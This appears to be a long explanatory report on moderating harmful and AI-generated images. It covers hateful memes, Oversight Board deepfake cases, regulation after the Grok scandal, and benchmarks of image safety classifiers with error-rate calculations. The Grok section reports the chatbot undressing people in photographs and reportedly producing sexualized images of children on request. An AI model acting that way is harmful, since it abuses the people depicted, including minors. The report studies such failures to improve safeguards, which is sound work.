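In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) at Facebook built a dataset around this problem. It contains 10,000 memes, which are pictures with a short text on top. In one example, the text "love the way you smell today" is a compliment over a picture of roses but an insult over a picture of a skunk. Changing the text over the skunk to "skunks have a very particular smell" makes the meme harmless.

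The Hateful Memes Challenge started from more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. Researchers narrowed these to about 46,000 candidate memes and threw out any that contained slurs, since the text alone gives those away. Workers then rebuilt the memes with licensed stock photographs, and trained raters judged whether each new meme was hateful. For the hateful ones, the workers looked for the smallest change of picture or text that would make the meme harmless. The process took an average of 27 minutes per finished meme.

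Half the memes in the test set are hateful. In most of those, neither the picture nor the text is hateful on its own. Another 40% of the set are harmless variants of these memes, half with a new picture and half with new text. A filter that can't read the text will classify a hateful meme and its variant with the same picture identically, so it gets exactly one of the two right.

| | Accuracy on the test set |
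|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Best model using only the picture | 52.7% |
| Model using only the text | 62.8% |
| Best model using both | 69.5% |
| People | 84.7% |

*Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020), which describes the third-place entry in a competition on this dataset, gives a lower figure of 64.73% for the best model. By either figure, people were 15 to 20 percentage points ahead. People weren't perfect either, and the raters' agreement on which memes were hateful was 0.68.

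These models are six years old, and later scores on the dataset are hard to compare with theirs because the competition used a second test set. According to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), the organizers added harmless variants to this set that one of the 2020 models had got wrong. Current vision-language models can process the picture and the text together, as the task requires, but a service can lose this advantage if a simpler filter acts on only one of them. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) examines this problem in a small OpenAI model. In one of its examples, the word "blast" makes a racist joke about explosions over a picture of a man in traditional dress, but means a good time over a picture of friends at a concert. A filter that blocked the word would also block the harmless concert image.

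The best recent comparison may be the test on Bluesky posts, where Gemini 3.5 caught about two thirds of the harmful ones. Probably few of those posts were designed to be harmful only when image and text are combined, so the test doesn't show how well Gemini would do on memes like these.

An image generator's filter can read text that the user asks for inside the picture, but not text that the user adds after downloading it. For example, a user could generate a picture of a skunk and later add a caption that turns it into an insult.

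### How Meta found one fake and missed another

The Oversight Board is an outside body that reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions. Its *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) concerns two AI-generated nudes, one resembling a public figure from India and the other a public figure from the United States. Neither woman had consented to the image, and the Board decided that both images had to be removed.

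The Indian woman's picture showed her from behind with her face visible. An Instagram account that posted only AI-made images of Indian women had shared it next to a similar picture of her in beachwear, which was probably the original. A user reported it as pornography. Nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it, then closed the user's appeal the same way. Meta removed the picture only after the Board took up the case.

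Meta told the Board that it closes unreviewed reports only when its software hasn't detected a high likelihood of a violation, so the software presumably hadn't detected one in this picture. That result was correct under Meta's nudity policy, which banned close-ups of bare buttocks, because the picture wasn't a close-up. The Board notes that the picture would have complied with the rules if the woman had agreed to it.

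The American woman's picture showed someone groping her, and Meta handled it differently. Another user had already posted an identical copy, which Meta's specialists had judged a violation, and the company had stored its fingerprint. When the second copy appeared in a Facebook group for AI images, Meta's matching system removed it without anyone having to report it. The picture also broke the nudity policy because of the groping, so a classifier could have caught it from the image alone.

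The Oversight Board asked why Meta hadn't stored the Indian woman's picture as well. Meta answered that news reports had alerted it to the spread of the American picture, and that there had been no such reports about the Indian one. The Board warned Meta against relying too much on news coverage, because private individuals rarely get any. In a later case from Latin America, the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a reportedly AI-generated video impersonating a woman, and again called for stronger protection for people who aren't public figures.

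For real intimate photographs, Meta required some sign that the person hadn't agreed, such as a vengeful caption, a police record, a news story about a leak, or a complaint from someone whose face or name matched the person shown. The Board recommended also counting any context indicating that the image was AI-generated or manipulated. It accepted that this would sometimes remove a picture made with consent. But it rejected presuming that all intimate images are non-consensual, because that would remove too many legitimate pictures and Meta's automated tools couldn't yet apply it.

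The Board also explained in its decision that a label such as "made with AI" isn't enough here, because the harm comes from people sharing and looking at the picture, even if everyone knows it is fake. It had recommended labels in an earlier case about an altered video of President Biden, where the concern was that viewers would be misled. A label could likewise reduce the harm from a fake picture of a mayor taking a bribe.

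Even for sexual images, the harm can depend on the audience. The human rights group Witness told the Board about a deepfake of a Bangladeshi politician in a bikini, which could be especially damaging in Bangladesh but might not be actionable elsewhere.

### Grok: missed or permitted?

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results. The filter in the Indian case lacked context, but that is a less convincing explanation for what happened on X, because the system had the original photograph and the written instruction as well as the finished picture.

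Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Its announcement, summarized by Mann (2026) in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, cites reports of undressed images of people and sexualized images of children. Ofcom wrote that the images "may amount to" intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material.

The available figures come from researchers and campaigners. AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week around New Year, according to Computer Weekly. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of its sample, and 81% of those images showed people who appeared to be women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) states that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That number comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and no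 regulator had confirmed it when it came out.

IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that X announced in mid-January that Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal. Ofcom called the changes "a welcome development". According to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, Ofcom kept its investigation open, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, began its own. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its case in October. The European Commission is also investigating X, and Vergnolle, writing in December, treats the Commission's case as a test that European enforcement has yet to pass.

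A harmful image can get through for several reasons, and they need different repairs. X's internal records would distinguish them.

| What happened | What the records would show | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The filter missed the edit | A rule against it, and a low score | A better classifier, or more context |
| The policy permitted the edit | No rule against it, or a high score with no block | A different policy |
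| Nobody checked edits | A rule against it, and no score | A filter at that step |

The announcement in January supports the second explanation, at least for what came afterwards. A classifier recognizes an undressed photograph equally well in every country, so if Grok blocks such an edit only where it is illegal, the company has decided to permit it elsewhere. The announcement doesn't settle what happened in December, when X may have had a rule that its filter failed to enforce, or no filter on edits at all.

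The "minimal attire" figure has more than one possible explanation. A filter that looks for exposed genitals correctly applies its rule when it passes a picture of a woman in a bikini. If the rule doesn't cover who she is or whether she consented, a more accurate classifier won't help her.

Ofcom's investigation also covers risk assessment, which comes before any filter. British law requires a platform to assess the risk of illegal content before it makes a significant change to its service. A company that did this before launching photo editing would have had to consider requests to undress people and write down how the service should handle them.

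### What the EU ban depends on

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned certain AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026), nobody may supply or use an AI system that produces or alters realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's consent. The consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", in the wording quoted by Faisal (2026) in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*.

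Much of this depends on facts that an image filter can't see.

| Condition | What the finished picture shows |
|---|---|
| The material is realistic | Usually enough to decide |
| It shows intimate parts or sexually explicit activity | Usually enough, apart from borderline cases |
| The person is identifiable | A face, but not whose face it is |
| The person didn't consent | Nothing |

Identifiability is hard to judge because it depends on who is looking. A schoolgirl's classmates would recognize her at once, but the service would not. Consent also has to come from the person in the picture, and a ticked "I have permission" box records only the user's claim.

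Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the ban covers apps built to undress people and also some systems designed for other purposes. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) describes the test for providers as whether the system has adequate technical safeguards against such material, such as abuse detection. On this reading, a general image service must either reliably refuse to make realistic sexual images of real people or find out whether the people shown consented.

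A second ban covers child sexual abuse material. Consent doesn't matter there, and the missing fact is age.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a clarification that an edit doesn't count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of the intimate parts nor changes the nature of the sexual activity. Brightening a nude photograph, for example, presumably wouldn't count. A filter applying this rule has to compare the edited image with the original, because the edited image alone doesn't show whether the person was already nude.

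The scope of the bans is partly unsettled. A picture of a person in a bikini may not show "intimate parts", and the ban would then miss many of the pictures that caused the scandal over Grok. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply, with comments open until 8 January 2027. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) objects that legislators rushed the bans and added them through the wrong procedure.

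### What a service can add to the picture

A service can look for the missing facts elsewhere, but every additional source brings its own errors and takes some privacy from somebody.

| Added information | What it can show | How it goes wrong | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded photograph | Whose picture the edit starts from, and what changed | The photograph may be AI-made, or may show the user | The service processes pictures of people who never signed up |
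| Prompt | Names, relationships and purposes | Users lie or leave things out, and people share names | A log of private requests |
| Account history | A pattern, such as repeated sexual edits | New accounts have none, and a life-drawing teacher looks suspicious | Long-term monitoring of every user |
| Identity and consent records | That a particular adult agreed | Forgery, pressure, wrong face matches | A store of faces and documents linked to sexual images |
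| Report from the person shown | That the person objects | It comes late, and some reports are false | The person has to prove who they are |

The uploaded photograph is probably the most useful context, and the service already has it. A vision-language model can compare it with the edited image and check whether the person is wearing less. This would catch most requests to undress someone, and the service would not need to identify anyone. It would also flag harmless edits, such as a man removing his winter coat from a photo of himself, so the rule has to specify how much clothing an edit must remove before it is flagged.

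Age is harder to judge, because a service can only estimate it from a face. Suppose, as an invented example, that the estimates have a typical error (a standard deviation) of three years. A 17-year-old would then pass as 18 or older about 37% of the time. If the service instead requires an estimated age of 25, only 0.4% of 17-year-olds pass, but it rejects 84% of 22-year-olds. Any estimate that is off by a few years forces a similar choice between passing minors and rejecting adults. An identity document would establish a real person's age more precisely, but a generated person has no date of birth, so the service can judge only how old the person looks.

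Searching for a face in a database has another problem, which grows with the size of the database. Suppose 10,000 people have asked a service never to make sexual images of them, and the software wrongly matches two different faces once in a million comparisons. Each new face goes through 10,000 comparisons, so the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

At 100,000 people it is almost 10%. This protection also requires the service to store the faces of the people most worried about how others use their pictures.

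Consent records come closest to settling the legal question, but consent to one picture doesn't cover others, and people can change their minds, so a stored "yes" may be out of date. Consent can also be coerced, for example by an abusive partner standing behind the camera during the identity check.

Reports come from the person who knows best, but only after the picture exists. In the Indian case, another user's report didn't help because nobody read it in time. If someone makes a fake nude for himself and never publishes it, the woman in it has nothing to report. Reports are more useful against copies, because the service can fingerprint an image once someone has confirmed it. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

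A service can also avoid the question of consent by choosing a default. Suppose it receives 1,000 requests for sexual edits of uploaded photographs, of which 100 come from adults using pictures of themselves and 900 are abusive. If it blocks them all, it stops every abusive edit, wrongly blocks 100 harmless ones and needs no identity documents. If it checks identity instead, it might approve 90 of the harmless edits, but it might also mistakenly approve 18 of the abusive ones, and it would have to collect very sensitive records. For a general-purpose service, blocking everything seems clearly better, though a service for adult performers might reasonably decide otherwise.

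The same approach doesn't work well for the picture of the mayor and the envelope of cash. Blocking every realistic picture of a politician would also block satire and campaign posters, and the service's operators can't know whether the user will present the picture as a joke or as news.

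## Testing a classifier on generated images

Gore and nudity, unlike missing consent, are visible in the image, so a company can test how well a classifier detects them. It collects images, has people label them, runs the classifier and counts the errors. The error rates depend heavily on which images the company collects.

### Choosing the test images

Suppose a company tests a gore classifier on 100 pictures of severe injuries and 100 of puppies, and the classifier flags 95 of the injuries and none of the puppies. Its recall is 95% and its precision is 100%, but it may only have learned to detect red liquid. To find out, the company adds 100 near-harmless images, which look a bit like gore but don't break the policy, such as a nurse bandaging a cut hand or a house painter with red paint on his sleeves. If the classifier flags 60 of them, its precision falls to 61%.

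Harmless images reveal more about a classifier the more closely they resemble harmful ones. In the edited pairs from Piao and colleagues, for example, a classifier that reacts to a dark alley in the background will give both images the same answer and get one wrong.

The test images also have to resemble the ones the classifier will be used on. A classifier trained on photographs may do worse on watercolours. This difference between the training data and the data a classifier is used on is called distribution shift. A company that filters an image generator's output therefore needs generated images in its test, preferably from the generator it currently runs. Real images are useful for comparison, and they matter in their own right if users can upload photographs.

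An average over all the images can hide a serious weakness. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) gives the example of the 2018 *Gender Shades* audit, which tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a face. The programs were almost always right about lighter-skinned men, but their error rates for darker-skinned women exceeded 30%. After the audit, the companies it named updated their programs and substantially narrowed the gap.

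So a good test reports errors separately by type of harm and by who or what the image shows. This takes a lot of images. If a company divides 10,000 images by 11 types of harm, real or generated, two genders and three ranges of skin colour, it gets 132 groups of about 76 images. If half of each group is harmless, 38 images are left for measuring the false positive rate. The usual margin of error for a rate p measured on n images is

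margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a rate of 10% measured on 38 images, the 95% margin of error is about 9.5 percentage points either way, almost as large as the rate itself. A company therefore has to choose the combinations that matter most, such as gender and nudity, and collect extra images for those.

### UnsafeBench

In UnsafeBench, the reference study of 2024, Qu and colleagues compared five older image classifiers and three vision-language models. They took 11 categories of harm from OpenAI's content policy for DALL-E, including hate, violence, deception and spam. They used 158 search phrases based on these categories to collect real images from LAION-5B and generated ones from Lexica, an online gallery whose images come mostly from Stable Diffusion.

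Two of the researchers labelled each image, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement was 0.47, so some of the errors counted against the classifiers are on images that people also disagree about. The researchers excluded images they couldn't judge, such as blurry ones or ones with unreadable text. This removed 13% of the real images and 29% of the generated ones, leaving about 10,000. A filter in use has to decide about such images too, so the results on generated images may somewhat overstate how well the classifiers would work in use.

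The wording of the question also mattered. GPT-4V had an F1 of 0.61 when the researchers simply asked it to classify an image as safe or unsafe, and 0.71 when they gave it their definitions and told it to forget its own. For the main results, they asked each vision-language model the question in three ways and took the majority answer.

GPT-4V had the best overall score, which was almost the same on real and generated images. The scores for individual categories varied much more.

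| GPT-4V's F1 | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| All categories | 0.712 | 0.707 |
| Political | 0.605 | 0.909 |
| Shocking | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Hate | 0.556 | 0.254 |
| Deception | 0.827 | 0.422 |

The lower rows show large gains and losses that nearly cancel out in the top row's total. A company that saw only the top row might therefore conclude it could use GPT-4V on generated images without further testing.

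### Why the score on hate fell

Precision depends on the base rate, so F1 falls when harmful images become rarer, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. The drop in F1 from 0.556 to 0.254 therefore doesn't by itself show that GPT-4V is much worse at recognizing hate in generated images.

Across both sources combined, GPT-4V missed 14% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 43% of the others, while Q16 missed 31% and wrongly flagged 17%. The table shows what F1 would be on each source if these error rates were the same for both, given that 26% of the real images and 7% of the generated ones were hateful.

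| | Real: reported | Real: calculated | Generated: reported | Generated: calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.556 | 0.558 | 0.254 | 0.228 |
| Q16 | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.336 | 0.356 |

The shares of 26% and 7% are guesses that fit the reported scores, but the same pair fits two very different classifiers, and the average of the two shares is close to the 16% that the combined results imply. Most of the drop could therefore have occurred because few of the generated images are hateful. The scores are weak evidence that either classifier is worse at recognizing hate in generated images.

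Comparing the miss rate and the false positive rate for each source would avoid this problem, because neither depends on how common harmful images are. A researcher who prefers F1 can instead keep the share of harmful images the same in each source.

### Photographs, paintings and grids

The results on sexual images are better evidence of distribution shift. The table leaves out Q16, which isn't designed to detect nudity.

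| F1 on sexual images | Real | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| LAION's detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| InstructBLIP, an open vision-language model | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA, an open vision-language model | 0.674 | 0.866 |

Five of the seven scores fell and two rose. If only the share of sexual images had changed, all seven would have moved in the same direction, so the error rates of at least some classifiers must have changed.

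Training data explains part of this. LAION's detector and NudeNet learned from real images and did worse on generated ones, while MultiHeaded learned only from generated images and did better on them. MultiHeaded's F1 on violence also rose, from 0.247 on real images to 0.533 on generated ones. But LLaVA, a general-purpose model not trained specifically on generated images, had the largest gain on sexual images, so there must be other reasons too.

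To find out why the classifiers made mistakes, Qu and colleagues sorted the misclassified images into clusters of similar pictures and looked at the most typical image in each. Many of the generated images in these clusters looked like paintings or drawings, and many were grids of four or nine smaller pictures.

The researchers then tested both features directly. They took 40 real images that the classifiers had correctly flagged, half sexual and half violent. They used Stable Diffusion to turn each one into an oil painting at six strengths, from barely noticeable to obvious. They also arranged each image in grids of 2 by 2, 3 by 3 and 4 by 4. They checked the results and discarded those whose content had changed, which left 17 originals and 153 altered versions. NudeNet, LAION's detector and Q16 generally classified fewer of these versions correctly as the painting effect got stronger and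 the grids got larger.

This supports their explanation, but the test is small. Each of the 17 images changes the score by about 6 percentage points, and the set covered both sex and violence. The researchers also started from images that the classifiers had got right, so altering them could only lower the score. Redrawing the images as ordinary photographs would have shown how much of the drop came from the painting style rather than from the redrawing itself.

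Qu and colleagues also found that small, deliberately designed alterations to an image could change the output of most of the classifiers, and that this was somewhat easier with generated images than with real ones.

### Retraining on the same kind of images

An obvious remedy is to train on generated images. Qu and colleagues trained new classifiers on 80% of UnsafeBench and tested them on the remaining 20%, then on five collections from other sources.

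| F1 | Rest of UnsafeBench | Average of five other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifiers on CLIP embeddings | 0.859 | 0.752 |
| LLaVA with extra training | 0.844 | 0.836 |
| GPT-4V, not retrained | 0.717 | 0.830 |

The simple classifiers did best on images from the collection they were trained on but worst on the others. A company that tested only on held-back images from its own collection would have picked the simple classifiers. It would also have found that the retrained LLaVA led GPT-4V by about 0.13, a lead that almost disappears on the other collections.

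This is partly because the other collections have their own definitions of harm, not only because of how the images look. One collection consists of the morality ratings behind Q16, on which the simple classifiers scored only 0.365. A classifier that correctly applies the definition it learned from UnsafeBench can lose points on such a collection.

### T2I-RiskyPrompt: a test with no harmless prompts

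UnsafeBench's generated images are now several years old. *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a more recent benchmark by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, contains 6,432 prompts in 14 categories, including sex, violence, drug crime, company logos, cartoon characters and political figures. The researchers generated two images per prompt with each of eight open generators and counted a prompt as successful if at least one of the two was risky.

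Stable Diffusion 1.4, the oldest version tested, produced a risky image for 79.0% of the prompts, and Stable Diffusion 3 for 92.3%. For drug crime, the figure rose from 74.1% to 98.7%. Zhang and colleagues think newer generators carry more risk because they follow instructions better. But they had used Stable Diffusion 3 and another generator, FLUX, to select the prompts and had discarded those that didn't work, which partly explains the high scores for these two. HiDream, which wasn't used to select prompts, still reached 90.3%, so the trend probably isn't just an effect of the selection.

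They tested filters only on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the share of prompts that still produced a risky image with each filter in place, so lower is better.

| Filter | All categories | Explicit pornography | Weapons and conflict | Bloody content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 97.6% | 84.6% | 67.6% |
| Keyword list | 11.9% | 2.1% | 22.2% | 11.6% |
| Text classifier | 17.0% | 1.3% | 11.0% | 26.1% |
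| LAION's detector | 66.2% | 17.2% | 81.6% | 67.0% |
| Q16 | 51.0% | 83.4% | 36.5% | 18.0% |

The two image classifiers performed roughly as their training would suggest. LAION's detector stopped most of the pornographic images and almost nothing else, while Q16 stopped most of the bloody images but let most of the pornographic ones through. The averages in the first column make both classifiers look poor, though at least one does its job fairly well.

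The keyword list's win is more surprising, because such lists often fail on Midjourney's and Microsoft's services. The researchers conclude that risks are generally easier to spot in prompts than in images. But this test suited the list unusually well. The researchers wrote a new list for the test because existing ones didn't cover all the categories, and they had used a language model to rewrite the prompts so that each stated its risky content clearly.

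The comparison also has no harmless prompts, so we can't tell how often the keyword list would wrongly block one. All the images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the results don't show how well any of the image filters would work on the newer generators in the same study.

### When a classifier does the counting

Labelling tens of thousands of images by hand is expensive, so researchers often use a classifier to count the harmful ones. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) used LlavaGuard to classify images from 17 open generators released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share classified as unsafe rose by about six percentage points per year. Hate and self-harm rose fastest, while nudity stayed flat.

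The rise doesn't necessarily mean that developers became more careless. Friedrich and colleagues point out that greater capability and realism raise a generator's measured rates by themselves. Part of the rise could also come from the classifier used as the judge. If it detects violence more easily in realistic pictures than in clumsy ones, it will report more violence as generators improve, even when people would see the same amount.

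In the same study, the measured share of unsafe images depended heavily on the classifier. Friedrich and colleagues trained generators on data containing 0% to 9.6% unsafe images and had four classifiers score the output. For the generator trained on no images that LlavaGuard considered unsafe, the classifiers' estimates of unsafe output ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. Each classifier has its own policy and threshold, so there may be no single correct number.

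The four classifiers did agree that the generators trained at full scale became less safe as the share of unsafe training images rose. A classifier with poor absolute numbers can therefore still help a company compare two versions of one generator, especially when both produce images in a similar style, as they did here. Generators released in 2022 and 2026 differ in far more than their training data, so the classifier's errors are less likely to cancel out in a comparison.

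The classifiers also often disagreed on individual images. LlavaGuard had classified 7.85 million AI-generated training images as safe. At least one of the other three classifiers flagged 14.7% of those images, but two or more flagged only 1.0%.

Comparing a classifier's results with a small set of human labels can show whether it is unreliable. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, two people labeled 400 generated images and settled their differences by discussion. Stable Diffusion's checker matched the final labels on 59.0% of the images, a classifier from the earlier study *Unsafe Diffusion* on 73.5%, and an online service, Moderation API, on 89.2%. The researchers then used Moderation API to count unsafe images. Choosing Stable Diffusion's checker because it was familiar would have meant misclassifying about two images in five, probably in part because it looks only for sexual content.

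### Harmful diagrams and documents

Newer generators can also make kinds of harmful images that older ones couldn't. Early versions of Stable Diffusion rarely produced a readable paragraph, so nobody needed to test a filter on forged documents. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 recent generators, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro, on requests for images that people can use to cause harm, such as fabricated records, fake app screens and posters that give dangerous medical advice. Such images can be harmful without showing nudity or blood.

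The generators refused only 2.45% of the 669 requests on average. Better generators tended to make more effective harmful images. Three language models scored each image from 1 to 5 for how fully it realized the harmful request. Of GPT Image 2's images, 94.6% scored above 4, compared with 24.8% for Gemini Nano Banana, one of the weaker generators in the test.

Zhu and colleagues then ran several filters on 500 of the images that people had confirmed as harmful and on 200 harmless images of the same types.

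| Filter | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, image only | 14.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, prompt and image | 43.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general policy | 62.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with separate conditions | 90.8% | 0.0% |

LlavaGuard's recall had been about 90% on images from its own collection. ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmless images as often as harmful ones, so its flags didn't help tell them apart. These filters learned mostly from images that look violent, sexual or hateful, unlike a forged record. Including the prompt with the image nearly tripled Llama Guard 4's recall, presumably because the prompt often makes the image's purpose clearer.

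The bottom row is the researchers' own method. For each of five ways an image can help someone do harm, GPT-5.4 checks three conditions and looks for context that would make the image harmless. This resembles CLUE, which splits a rule into preconditions, and its test result has the same weakness. The researchers wrote the conditions for the same kinds of harm they used to build the test, so 90.8% is probably higher than the method would score on harms they hadn't thought of.

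The zeros in the last column also need caution. When a classifier makes no errors on 200 images, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, by the common rule of dividing 3 by the number of images. Eight of the ten set-ups that Zhu and colleagues tested flagged none of the harmless images, which suggests those images were fairly easy. They had the right format, such as a chart or a screenshot, but their content may not have been close to harmful. A harder set might include a hospital's poster about overdoses or a forged letter made as a prop for a school play.

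### Wrongly flagged nudes

Some errors mainly affect particular kinds of people or pictures, and art is the best-documented case. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested three free nudity classifiers: NudeNet; OpenNSFW2, based on a model from Yahoo; and Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble. The artists' rights group Don't Delete Art gave them 143 contemporary works that platforms such as Instagram had censored. The researchers added 3,173 nudes from WikiArt, an online art collection, and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit.

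They treated all the art as harmless, so every flag in the first four rows of the table is a false positive.

| Share flagged | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censored artworks | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| WikiArt nudes | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| WikiArt nudes of women | 8.3% | 35.0% | 7.7% |
| WikiArt nudes of men | 5.5% | 35.7% | 4.5% |
| Pornography | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

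Private Detector flagged the least art but also missed 27.8% of the pornography. Riccio and colleagues conclude that it is more lenient about nudity and no better at recognizing art. NudeNet and OpenNSFW2 caught almost the same share of the pornography, but OpenNSFW2 flagged more than four times as many WikiArt nudes, so NudeNet was better at distinguishing art from pornography.

The censored works aren't a random sample of art. Platforms had already removed all of them, and about two thirds are photographs or photorealistic drawings, which probably look more like pornography to a classifier than a cubist painting does. These are hard cases, and the three classifiers gave different results for 83 of the 143 works. All three flagged 5 and all three passed the other 55.

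NudeNet and Private Detector flagged women significantly more often than men. OpenNSFW2 flagged both about equally, though at a rate that would make it useless for an art site. It flagged 50.8% of the nude women in works from before 1800 and 20.6% of those in works from after 2000, perhaps because earlier painters tended to show bodies more realistically.

These results are hard to combine with UnsafeBench. Qu and colleagues count explicit content as unsafe in any style, though they call this an open question. If NudeNet allows an oil painting of a nude woman, that can count as an error in UnsafeBench and a correct answer in Riccio and colleagues' test. Training it on more painted nudes labelled "unsafe" would improve its score on the first test and probably lower it on the second. A service has to decide whether it allows artistic nudes before it can tell which test measures the errors it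 cares about.

### Who gets flagged more often

A classifier can flag pictures of women more often without making more mistakes about them, because the generator may sexualize women more. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which estimate how good people will find an image. Developers use these models to improve a generator's output. The researchers started from prompts such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone" and adjusted the generator's starting noise to get higher scores.

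Adjusting images with a reward model called PickScore raised the share that a nudity classifier flagged by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. A classifier that is harsher on women could have exaggerated this difference, but Abdel Magid and colleagues also measured how much of each visible person was bare skin, which rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. So the adjusted images did show women with fewer clothes on, although nothing in the prompts called for it.

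Someone who asks for a picture of a woman with a phone may therefore be blocked more often even if the classifier makes no mistakes. People have to label the images to find out how much of the difference comes from classifier mistakes, as in this invented example.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 60 | 20 |
| Flagged and in fact sexual | 40 | 10 |
| Wrongly flagged | 20 | 10 |
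| False positive rate | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The classifier flags images of women three times as often as images of men, but its false positive rate is only about twice as high for women. Retraining the classifier could remove the 20 wrongful flags. Preventing the other 40 would require a better generator, since the users hadn't asked for sexual pictures.

Sorting the test images by gender can introduce errors of its own. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, generated 26,400 faces with two versions of Stable Diffusion and ran three programs that guess gender. The programs got women wrong more often than men, especially women whom the prompt had described with a negative word such as "untrustworthy". (The study counts the gender in the prompt as correct, so some of these errors may belong to the generator.)

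Suppose an auditor uses such a program to sort 1,000 harmless pictures of women and 1,000 of men by gender. The nudity classifier wrongly flags 10% of the women and 4% of the men, but the gender program labels 200 of the women as men. If those 200 are typical, the group labeled as men has a false positive rate of 5%, and the measured gap shrinks from six points to five. If they include many of the women the nudity classifier wrongly flagged, the gap could nearly vanish or reverse.

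Ordinary generator output contains too few darker-skinned people to measure precisely how often a classifier wrongly flags them. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), people rated 86.5% of the generated images they saw as showing one of the three lightest of six skin types. In a test of 1,000 such images, at most 135 would show a darker-skinned person. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of each group, the margin of error would be almost four percentage points either way for darker-skinned people and one and a half for lighter-skinned people. A classifier could therefore be twice as likely to flag darker-skinned people by mistake without the test showing it clearly. Such differences can be very large in other image software. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* cites a NIST evaluation of face recognition in which false positive rates differed between groups by orders of magnitude.

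Ages were just as skewed, with people rating 74% of the images in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* as showing someone between 18 and 34. A test on such images would reveal little about errors on pictures of the elderly.

A tester can correct this by requesting equal numbers. Doh and colleagues generated 200 faces for every combination of race, gender and description. But equal numbers of images don't guarantee equal content. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) found that in nude images from several Stable Diffusion models, 54% of the male ones stopped at the waist or otherwise left out the genitals, while only 18% of the female ones hid them. A classifier that looks for exposed genitals would miss more of the men in such a test because of how the generator had framed them. The same study found that the nudes showed mostly White or Asian people, so a test of recall has the same shortage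 of darker-skinned people as a test of false positives.

Body type has received less attention. In their review of earlier work, Riccio and colleagues mention that skin-area rules tend to misclassify people in bikinis, especially people with larger bodies, whose skin fills more of the frame at the same distance. A learned classifier may make a similar mistake if its training data contained few larger people in ordinary swimwear. Riccio and colleagues didn't measure this, but a company with an image generator could do so fairly easily by generating pictures of people in the same swimsuit and pose at several body sizes and comparing the classifier's scores.

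## Setting thresholds and combining filters

After measuring a classifier's error rates, a company must choose a threshold, the score above which it blocks an image. The best threshold depends on how common harmful images are on the service and how much damage each kind of mistake does.

### One million images a day

Suppose a service produces one million images in a day and 0.5% of them are harmful. Its filter has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%.

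| | Filter blocks | Filter allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Harmless | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |

The filter blocks 14,700 images, of which 4,750 are harmful, so its precision is 32%. About two out of three blocked images are harmless, even though the filter correctly allows 99% of harmless images. This happens because the other 1% of harmless images outnumber all the harmful ones.

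For a recall r, a false positive rate f and a base rate b, the general formula is

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))
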